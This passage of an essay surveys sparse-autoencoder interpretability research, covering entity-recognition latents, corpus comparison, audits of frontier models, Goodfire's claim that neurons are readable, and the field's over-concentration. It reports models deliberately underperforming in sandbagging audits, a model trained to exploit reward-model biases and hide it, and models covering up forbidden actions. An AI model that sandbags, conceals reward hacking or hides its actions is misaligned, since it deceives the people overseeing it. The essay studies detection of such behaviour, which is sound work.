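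Here $\bar{a}_f$ is the latent's average activation on the chosen tokens, and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. A latent active half the time has its average activation multiplied by 0.69, while one active once in 10,000 tokens has it multiplied by 9.2, so rare latents rank higher. The autoencoders consistently helped the guesser, but starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is:", worked better.

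Auditors may also skip autoencoders because they take too long to train. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors had to work out which models were deliberately underperforming, and they didn't use autoencoders because they would have had to train one for every model. Afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming on purpose, they tried ready-made autoencoders on two of the models and found latents that might count as weak evidence of deliberate errors. They remained "largely divided" over how much this would have helped.

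### Whether a model recognises a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and co-authors including Neel Nanda reported one of the best-known discoveries from the boom. Ferrando and Obeso, who did the work at MATS, wanted to know why a language model sometimes responds that it has no information about a person and sometimes makes up an answer.

They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model got at least two facts right about a name, they counted the name as known. If it got them all wrong, they counted it as unknown, and they dropped anything in between. For each latent *j* and each type of name *t*, they then calculated:

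$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$$

The two terms on the right are the fractions of unknown and known names on which the latent fires. The team chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They would therefore choose a latent that scored 0.6 on every type over one that scored 0.95 on players but 0.1 on songs. They found a latent for known names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The latent for known names fired on "Michael Jordan", and the one for unknown names fired on "Michael Joordan".

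The latents also affected what the model did. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B normally declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. When the team turned up the latent for unknown names, the model declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous player. When they turned up the latent for known names, it invented facts about a player who didn't exist. The team traced part of the mechanism to attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some of these heads normally collect facts from a name, and turning up the latent for unknown names made them attend less to it. The effects on behaviour were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in a Llama model.

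The discovery is real, but it doesn't fit the category of unknown concepts well. Ferrando and colleagues sorted the names into known and unknown before they chose the latents, so they had the labels a probe needs and could have used DiffMean, a simple method that steered better than autoencoders in AxBench. Their main comparison was with random latents, which shows that the chosen latents were special but not that finding them required an autoencoder. Other researchers had already trained probes on names and found that the probes' performance was related to how accurately the model answered questions about those names.

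The team also found a latent in another small chat model that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which is well above chance but too low to rely on. Nobody seems to have used either result to audit a deployed model. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later concluded that the work mattered more as evidence that autoencoders can find surprising things than for what it revealed about made-up answers.

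### Describing large collections of text

The best evidence that sparse autoencoders help with discovery without labels comes from a use that early researchers hardly discussed. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) used an autoencoder to study texts instead of the model that reads them. Nick Jiang, of Berkeley, and Xiaoqing Sun, of MIT, did this work at MATS, again with Nanda.

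They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each latent's highest value in that text. This gave them a list of tens of thousands of labelled concepts for every text. Llama only processes the texts, so they can come from any model, including one whose activations are secret. To compare two collections, the team counted how many texts in each activated a given latent and looked at the largest differences. They then improved the labels of the top 200 latents, had a language model turn them into at most ten hypotheses, and had another check the hypotheses against the texts.

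Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare Grok-4's responses with those of nine other leading models, and found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in a question about 20 percentage points more often. They also tried the obvious alternative of having a language model read pairs of responses and list the differences. The autoencoder found larger differences on average, and the language model cost two to eight times as much. Part of the saving comes from being able to reuse the latents for one set of responses in any number of comparisons.

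The method can also find concepts that turn up together for no obvious reason. The team measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of texts that contain concept *i*, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the concepts are unrelated and 1 if they appear only together. Suppose ten texts in 1,000 are in Croatian, and only those ten have emojis. The score is log(0.01 / 0.0001) divided by −log 0.01, which is 1, even though 99% of the collection has neither. The team planted rare combinations like this among ordinary texts. The autoencoder recovered them, while a language model asked to look for odd correlations found them only with some orderings of the texts.

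One use of sparse autoencoders was to find correlations in the data that the Allen Institute's Tulu-3 model had learned from. In a sample of 10,000 examples, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with latents for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, and sometimes used it on coding problems too, especially those with several parts and a named character. The language model baseline did not find the correlation. This quirk is harmless, but a developer would want to find a dangerous one in the same way.

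These results are much better than those from the audits, partly because the team compared the autoencoder with a method that does the same job. But the language model baselines were the team's own adaptations of earlier methods, and the team mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2025, so newer models may close the gap. Goodfire, the company that trained the autoencoder, had also removed many latents for harmful concepts, and safety investigators often need those latents.

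University researchers got similar results on other data. To study headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of whole texts, and kept the latents that predicted clicks. Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or counting phrases, and that human raters found them more helpful. Movva and colleagues also studied preference data, the human judgements between pairs of responses that developers use to train chatbots. Raters in this data often favoured toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. Knowing this before training could help a developer.

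### Use in audits of real models

Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders on models it was about to release, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) describes autoencoder features as one of several "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The others include attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features lead to its output, and activation oracles.

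Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's internal features during misbehaviour. According to an unofficial summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which latents had influenced its behaviour. Their labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". If such latents are active when a model breaks a rule, that is some evidence that the violation wasn't an innocent mistake, but it is not conclusive, because labels can be wrong and a model may represent suspicion without trying to avoid it.

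OpenAI has also used them to investigate misbehaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how the company's researchers had compared a model before and after a problematic round of training. They started with the latents whose activity had changed most, which gave them a list of possible causes before they had a theory of what had gone wrong.

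Sparse autoencoders did reach real safety work, which their harshest critics tend to understate. It is much harder to tell whether they changed the outcome of any audit, because the laboratories used them together with other tools and system cards are not controlled comparisons. In a 2026 test, Anthropic gave AI predictors a transcript and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some predictors also had a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that puts activations into words. None did better than a predictor with only the transcript. Because the predictors were given the claim, the test provides little evidence about whether the tools help investigators come up with one.

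### How much of the boom these uses needed

The researchers behind these uses mostly took an autoencoder that already existed, or trained a fairly ordinary one.

| Use | Who did it | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names | MATS participants | Mainly Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope |
| Hidden words and instructions | MATS participants, with Anthropic | Public ones for Gemma and Llama |
| AuditBench | Anthropic fellows and MATS participants, with Anthropic | Goodfire's, for Llama |
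| Comparing collections of text | MATS participants | Goodfire's, for Llama |
| Headlines | University researchers | Their own, trained on text embeddings |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its own |

All of this work needed the basic method from 2023 and a way to label latents automatically. Most of it also needed a large autoencoder that someone had already released. None of these projects seems to have depended on the small differences between activation rules that many papers studied in 2024. Ferrando and Obeso used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders, for example, but nothing suggests that they would have missed their latents with a TopK autoencoder. By a generous count, perhaps ten or fifteen earlier papers and releases mattered directly, out of a boom that produced 105 LessWrong posts in 2024 alone.

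Newcomers contributed to the useful work. They did half of the projects in the table, and the latent that predicted wrong answers came from an autoencoder released by Joseph Bloom, a former MATS participant. Ferrando and Obeso also thanked Bussmann, Leask, Karvonen and Rager for their input during the programme. People who had spent months training autoencoders were presumably good at explaining what the latents could and couldn't do, and a count of papers doesn't include that kind of help.

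## Whether too many people chose the same subject, and what they chose next

Sparse autoencoders could be useful and still have attracted too many people. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took roughly this view in December 2025, when it called them a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough "to justify the field's levels of investment".

The team did not say how much work on sparse autoencoders would have been right. The only estimate of how much there was is rough, so the team's verdict is an informed impression. It also applies more to the last people to join than to the first. The early work could have been well worth doing even if teams that joined late would have done more good elsewhere.

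### What an extra team adds

Suppose each team that works on a problem has a 10% chance of a breakthrough, and that the teams succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of *n* teams succeeds is:

$$1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

Ten teams have a 65% chance of solving the problem and thirty have a 96% chance, so the extra twenty add 31 percentage points. If those twenty worked on a second problem, just as hard and important, they would have an 88% chance of solving it. The expected number of solved problems would rise from 0.96 to 1.53.

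The two problems don't have to be equally good for this to hold. Keeping all thirty teams on the first problem is better only if a breakthrough on the second is worth less than about 35% as much, or if each team's chance of one is below about 1.8%.

A defender of the boom could say that the chance was that low. With the help available in 2024, a newcomer could make progress on sparse autoencoders, but might have had almost no chance of a breakthrough on detecting deception. If each team has a 1% chance of that breakthrough, the chance that at least one of twenty teams succeeds is only about 18%, and it is better for them to stay with sparse autoencoders.

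The assumption of independence matters more, because teams that use the same method share its limits. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) wrote that every sparse autoencoder he knew of reconstructed activations very badly. He estimated that when a reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders replaced the activations at a single layer, the language model usually predicted text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Leo Gao basically agreed. Neel Nanda thought that the claim seemed true but that converting the loss into computation was difficult.

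If a limit like this is built into the method, every team will run into it, whether there are ten teams or thirty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method can produce a breakthrough and that, if it can, each team has a 20% chance of achieving one. Each team's overall chance is still 10%, but going from ten teams to thirty adds very little to the chance that any of them succeeds.

| Assumption | 10 teams on the first problem | 30 teams on the first problem | 20 teams on the second problem |
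|---|---|---|---|
| Independent teams, 10% each | 65% | 96% | 88% |
| Independent teams, but only 1% each on the second problem | 65% | 96% | 18% |
| Each problem's method has a 50% chance of being unable to work | 45% | 50% | 49% |

In the last row, moving twenty teams lowers the first problem's chance by only five points and gives the second a 49% chance. Real limits are rarely so absolute. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders reduced feature absorption a good deal, so some later teams did get around a fault that others had run into.

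An extra team can also look for a limit that all the methods share, instead of another improvement. If one of the thirty teams found out early that the method couldn't work, the other twenty-nine could move to another subject. Very few people looked for such a limit during the boom's busiest year. Part of the waste therefore came from how researchers divided the work, and a smaller field would have had the same problem if everyone in it designed activation rules.

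The arithmetic also leaves out training. A newcomer who finds nothing may still learn a lot, but that favours sparse autoencoders only if the newcomer would have learned less on another subject. Suppose a breakthrough is worth 100 units. With independent teams and equal problems, spreading out is worth about 57 units more than staying together, or nearly three for each of the twenty teams that move. To make up for that, the training each of those teams gets from a sparse autoencoder project would have to be worth at least that much more than the training it would get elsewhere. This is far from certain, because fellows who studied other subjects also got good starts.

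Sparse autoencoders probably took up a fifth or less of AI safety research, which is a large share for one method but not an absurd one. The case for overcrowding is stronger within mechanistic interpretability, where teams mostly used the same method and the same measures of success.

### How the choices became correlated

Many people can crowd into one subject without anybody choosing badly. If thirty newcomers each pick one of three equally good subjects at random, the chance that some subject attracts nobody is about one in 64,000. If three mentors instead each choose one subject at random for ten newcomers, that chance rises to 78%.

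MATS was closer to the second case, since a few mentors guided much of its work on sparse autoencoders. They had reasons for their choice, but a mistake by one mentor affected many more projects than a mistake by one student.

Software tools then encouraged more newcomers to choose the same subject. People tend to write code libraries for methods that others already use, and a library makes its method easier for the next newcomer.

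The large laboratories also set an example. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published on sparse autoencoders, but their researchers read one another's papers and built on one another's designs. A newcomer who took their shared interest as three independent endorsements would have overestimated the evidence for the method. Someone who hopes to join an interpretability team also has good reason to show skill with the method that team uses, even if they think another subject matters more.

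Funders can have a similar effect on people outside the laboratories and programmes, because everyone who needs a grant reads the same calls for proposals. It is unclear how much this contributed to the boom. Two funders supported members of Cunningham's team in 2023, before the method was popular, so they seem to have been backing an unusual idea rather than following a crowd.

Researchers may also have chosen the same subject independently because they have similar tastes. The Google DeepMind team sees a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own members, towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques.

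Choosing the same subject has some benefits. Because so many groups used Gemma Scope, they could check one another's results on the same autoencoders, and SAEBench would have been much less useful if every team had been working on something different. But the connections that drew people to the subject can also hide a shared error, because nobody is independent enough of the group to notice it.

### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

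By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had gone beyond its March decision on sparse autoencoders and given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. The team calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and first try the methods that take the least work, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. They develop new methods only when those fail. Nanda presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the team published it.

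The team continued some work on sparse autoencoders and released the Gemma Scope 2 collection that same year. It said it was still excited about autoencoder research that aims, for example, to find evidence that a model is scheming, but warned that this work already got a fair amount of attention. It thought a researcher could much more easily have a massive impact by studying reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

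Anthropic's researchers changed tools before they announced a change of priorities. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of latents with ordinary sentences. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation **x** and writes a description *z*. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes this error small:

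$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

Here *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which gives a higher reward when *R*(*z*) is closer to the original activation.

The error is also the first term of a sparse autoencoder's loss. The new method isn't impressive by that measure. It captured 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, whereas the BatchTopK autoencoder that Korznikov's team tested on Gemma 2 captured about 85%. The comparison is rough because the models differ. Still, a researcher in 2024 who looked only at reconstruction might well have dropped the idea.

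Its advantage is that people can read the output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* says that the results of sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves" and that trained researchers still have to interpret them. A few sentences can also relate several ideas to each other, while a single latent can't express much more than its label.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested both methods on a version of the hidden-goal game. They used a Claude Haiku 3.5 model that had learned from invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known errors. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoder on general text, without the invented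 documents.

Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause even when they couldn't search the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setup. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

The comparison was not perfectly even, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model being studied and its weights already held traces of the documents. The team had also extended the marking scheme to credit evidence from inside the model. Natural language autoencoders also produce false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the output might name a king who isn't in the passage. At a later layer, the output didn't mention reward models at all.

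*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a broader shift by Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had historically concentrated on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of detail.

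Lindsey's reasons have more to do with changes in the models than with the failures of sparse autoencoders. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led them to do it. A team could choose the same priorities and still have great hopes for decomposition in the long run.

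Two leading teams thus made similar moves within about a year. Their judgements weren't quite independent, because Google DeepMind's researchers described Lindsey's approach in their announcement and thanked him and several of his colleagues for feedback on it. But the teams had different models and different problems, and the shift at Anthropic followed incidents that no one at either company could have studied in 2024.

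### Goodfire's claim that neurons were readable all along

A more radical challenge came from Goodfire, which had trained the autoencoder that several MATS projects relied on. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a public interface for exploring a model's latents, and the company marked it as deprecated in February 2026. That autumn, its researchers argued that the main reason for training sparse autoencoders was mistaken.

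Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. He had helped produce some of it. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right shape. (A circuit is a group of connected units that together carry out some part of a model's computation.)

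The last layer of the same image model had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. When he made the model smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, one would expect individual neurons to combine unrelated concepts.

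For language models, his evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit covered what he calls neuron poles, the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. The 2023 attempt to have GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, had succeeded for under 2% of them. The model, the tools and the standard have all changed since then, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much neurons themselves have improved.

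He explains most of the remaining odd cases by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it originally detected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Someone with enough imagination can connect almost any two topics by a chain of associations, so this explanation, though appealing, needs a test. Researchers could predict a neuron's next offshoot before they see it, or check whether judges find equally convincing chains between topics paired at random. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

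*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's expert layers to zero on each run raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then studied individual neurons and described them. Using a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, and could simulate the neuron well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

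Some of these tests were easier than they sound. The 95% figure is for telling passages that activate a neuron from random text, and a description that mentions Colorado will rule out most random text. The simulation also applies to strong activations, whereas readers of Anthropic's 2024 paper found latents that didn't match their labels at weak activations. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic, and describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role for tornadoes.

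Researchers elsewhere had reached part of the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at ICML 2026, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoders are. Arora and Wu had earlier led AxBench, the benchmark on which autoencoders steered poorly.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried neurons on safety tasks. Neurons need no extra training or labels. Shone and Dunlap chose them by looking at which texts activate them and what they contribute to the model's output. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods and helped auditors find hidden behaviours. They also detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse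 than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neurons seem to share sparse autoencoders' weakness on tasks where people already know what they want to detect.

The Goodfire work is still contested. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's research while OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire. This suggests commercial interest in the research, but it isn't evidence for or against its claims about neurons.

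One limit on the challenge is that neurons exist only in certain layers. Many sparse autoencoders, including those behind several of the uses that held up, decompose the running total that passes between layers, where there are no neurons. A researcher who wants to know everything a model represents at that point still needs some way to split up the running total.

If Goodfire is even mostly right, though, the boom had a problem that the comparisons with probes didn't reveal. Many people improved a substitute for neurons, and far fewer checked whether modern models needed one. That shared assumption limited their work, like the shared limit in the earlier example. The newcomers of 2023 don't deserve all the blame, because the neurons in their small models did look unreadable and they didn't have AI agents that could run experiments on thousands of neurons. A few researchers also kept studying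 neurons throughout, so the field never relied entirely on one method.

### Where newcomers went next

Nobody has counted newcomers' projects for 2026, so it is hard to say how much they have spread out. The projects that are easy to find cover a wider range of methods than in 2024. For example, three projects from Anthropic's fellowship programme covered Anthropic's turn-averaged sparse autoencoders (June), a new way to read activations (October) and neurons (Shone and Dunlap, November). MATS participants have tested how well many different tools uncover secrets and hidden behaviours, which gives them less reason to favour one method than if they were trying to improve it.

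Applicants to MATS had also begun to question whether interpretability needs sparsity. *do we need sparsity afterall* describes a project that took about 20 hours over eight days, done for an application to Nanda's stream. The applicant worked directly on the neurons of Gemma 2 2B that had a large effect on the output. These were often interpretable without an autoencoder, and the applicant concluded that sparsity is helpful but not strictly necessary for some limited purposes. The result is small and comes from one small model, but the applicant tested an assumption, which few short projects did two years earlier.

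The October project looks more like 2024. Anthropic had introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table showing how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, here how changing an activation affects what comes later in the model. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in texts, weighting each equally.

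Other researchers soon improved it. The R-lens changed how the Jacobians are calculated, using layerwise relevance propagation. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey then developed the J++ lens, which Anthropic announced in October 2026, to deal with positions whose very noisy values spoil the average. If three positions gave 1.0, 1.2 and −4.0 for the same entry of the table, the plain average would be −0.6, while the average without the noisy value would be 1.1. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and learns how much weight to give each. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad groups.

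The work on these lenses closely resembles the autoencoder boom. A laboratory publishes a method, others find a flaw in its averaging or its activation rule, and improved versions follow with code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Ayonrinde had worked on sparse autoencoders at MATS in 2024. The J++ lens still gives a single table per layer, so people who use the J-lens can swap it in without changing anything else, much as autoencoder users could replace TopK with BatchTopK.

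One important difference is that the team compared the lenses on how reliably they reveal the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" when a question asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. This measure is much closer to what a user of the tool wants than reconstruction error was. Two quick follow-ups are also normal for a promising new method and don't amount to a boom.

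The earlier training also seems to have been of some use to the people who built the replacements. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the MATS study that found little benefit from autoencoders in probing, was one of the lead researchers on natural language autoencoders. An independent researcher, Chalnev, developed a closely related method at about the same time, so this subject was already getting crowded too.

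Newcomers seem to have spread across several methods, though they still follow the lead of a few laboratories. This is better for the field than having thirty teams work on one problem, because research on natural language autoencoders and research on neurons can fail for different reasons. The variety gives less protection against a mistake that all the laboratories share.

### Proxy tasks as another streetlight

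Judging research by proxy tasks was meant to fix some of this, but it can create its own streetlight effect. Researchers who insist on having a proxy task will tend to avoid safety problems that nobody can yet measure on today's models, just as earlier researchers preferred designs whose results they could plot on a curve.

Richard Ngo has a broader version of this worry. He thinks much of AI safety research no longer aims at the kind of understanding that could solve misalignment, and he sees pragmatic interpretability as a further step in that direction, though a more principled one than his other examples. The Google DeepMind team concedes that, strictly speaking, it has given up on complete reverse-engineering. It denies that it has given up on safety, because it thinks partial understanding can reduce the risk and complete understanding isn't necessary.

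The hidden-goal game shows how a good proxy task can mislead. Google DeepMind's researchers admire it, but they noticed that the investigators had a data set containing some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the challenge was searching for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that when their agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, the agents often searched for something like "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder added nothing in that case. A real model's bad goal may not come from any document, and an investigator may have no idea what to search for.

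Proxy tasks still have an advantage over the old measures because they can prove researchers wrong. Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests contradicted the team's own prediction, which a falling reconstruction error could not have done. The team also advises researchers to keep asking how a task might diverge from the real goal, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it stops tracking that goal.

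That advice is harder to follow in a ten-week fellowship than in a permanent team. AuditBench offers 56 models with planted behaviours and a success rate that a newcomer can try to raise by a few points. Such a project has most of what made BatchTopK attractive, including ready-made models, an existing baseline and a clear numerical result, and it is much closer to a real safety task. But if most newcomers choose it, their projects will all share whatever is unrealistic about planted behaviours, and the most successful tool may do well because of how researchers planted them.
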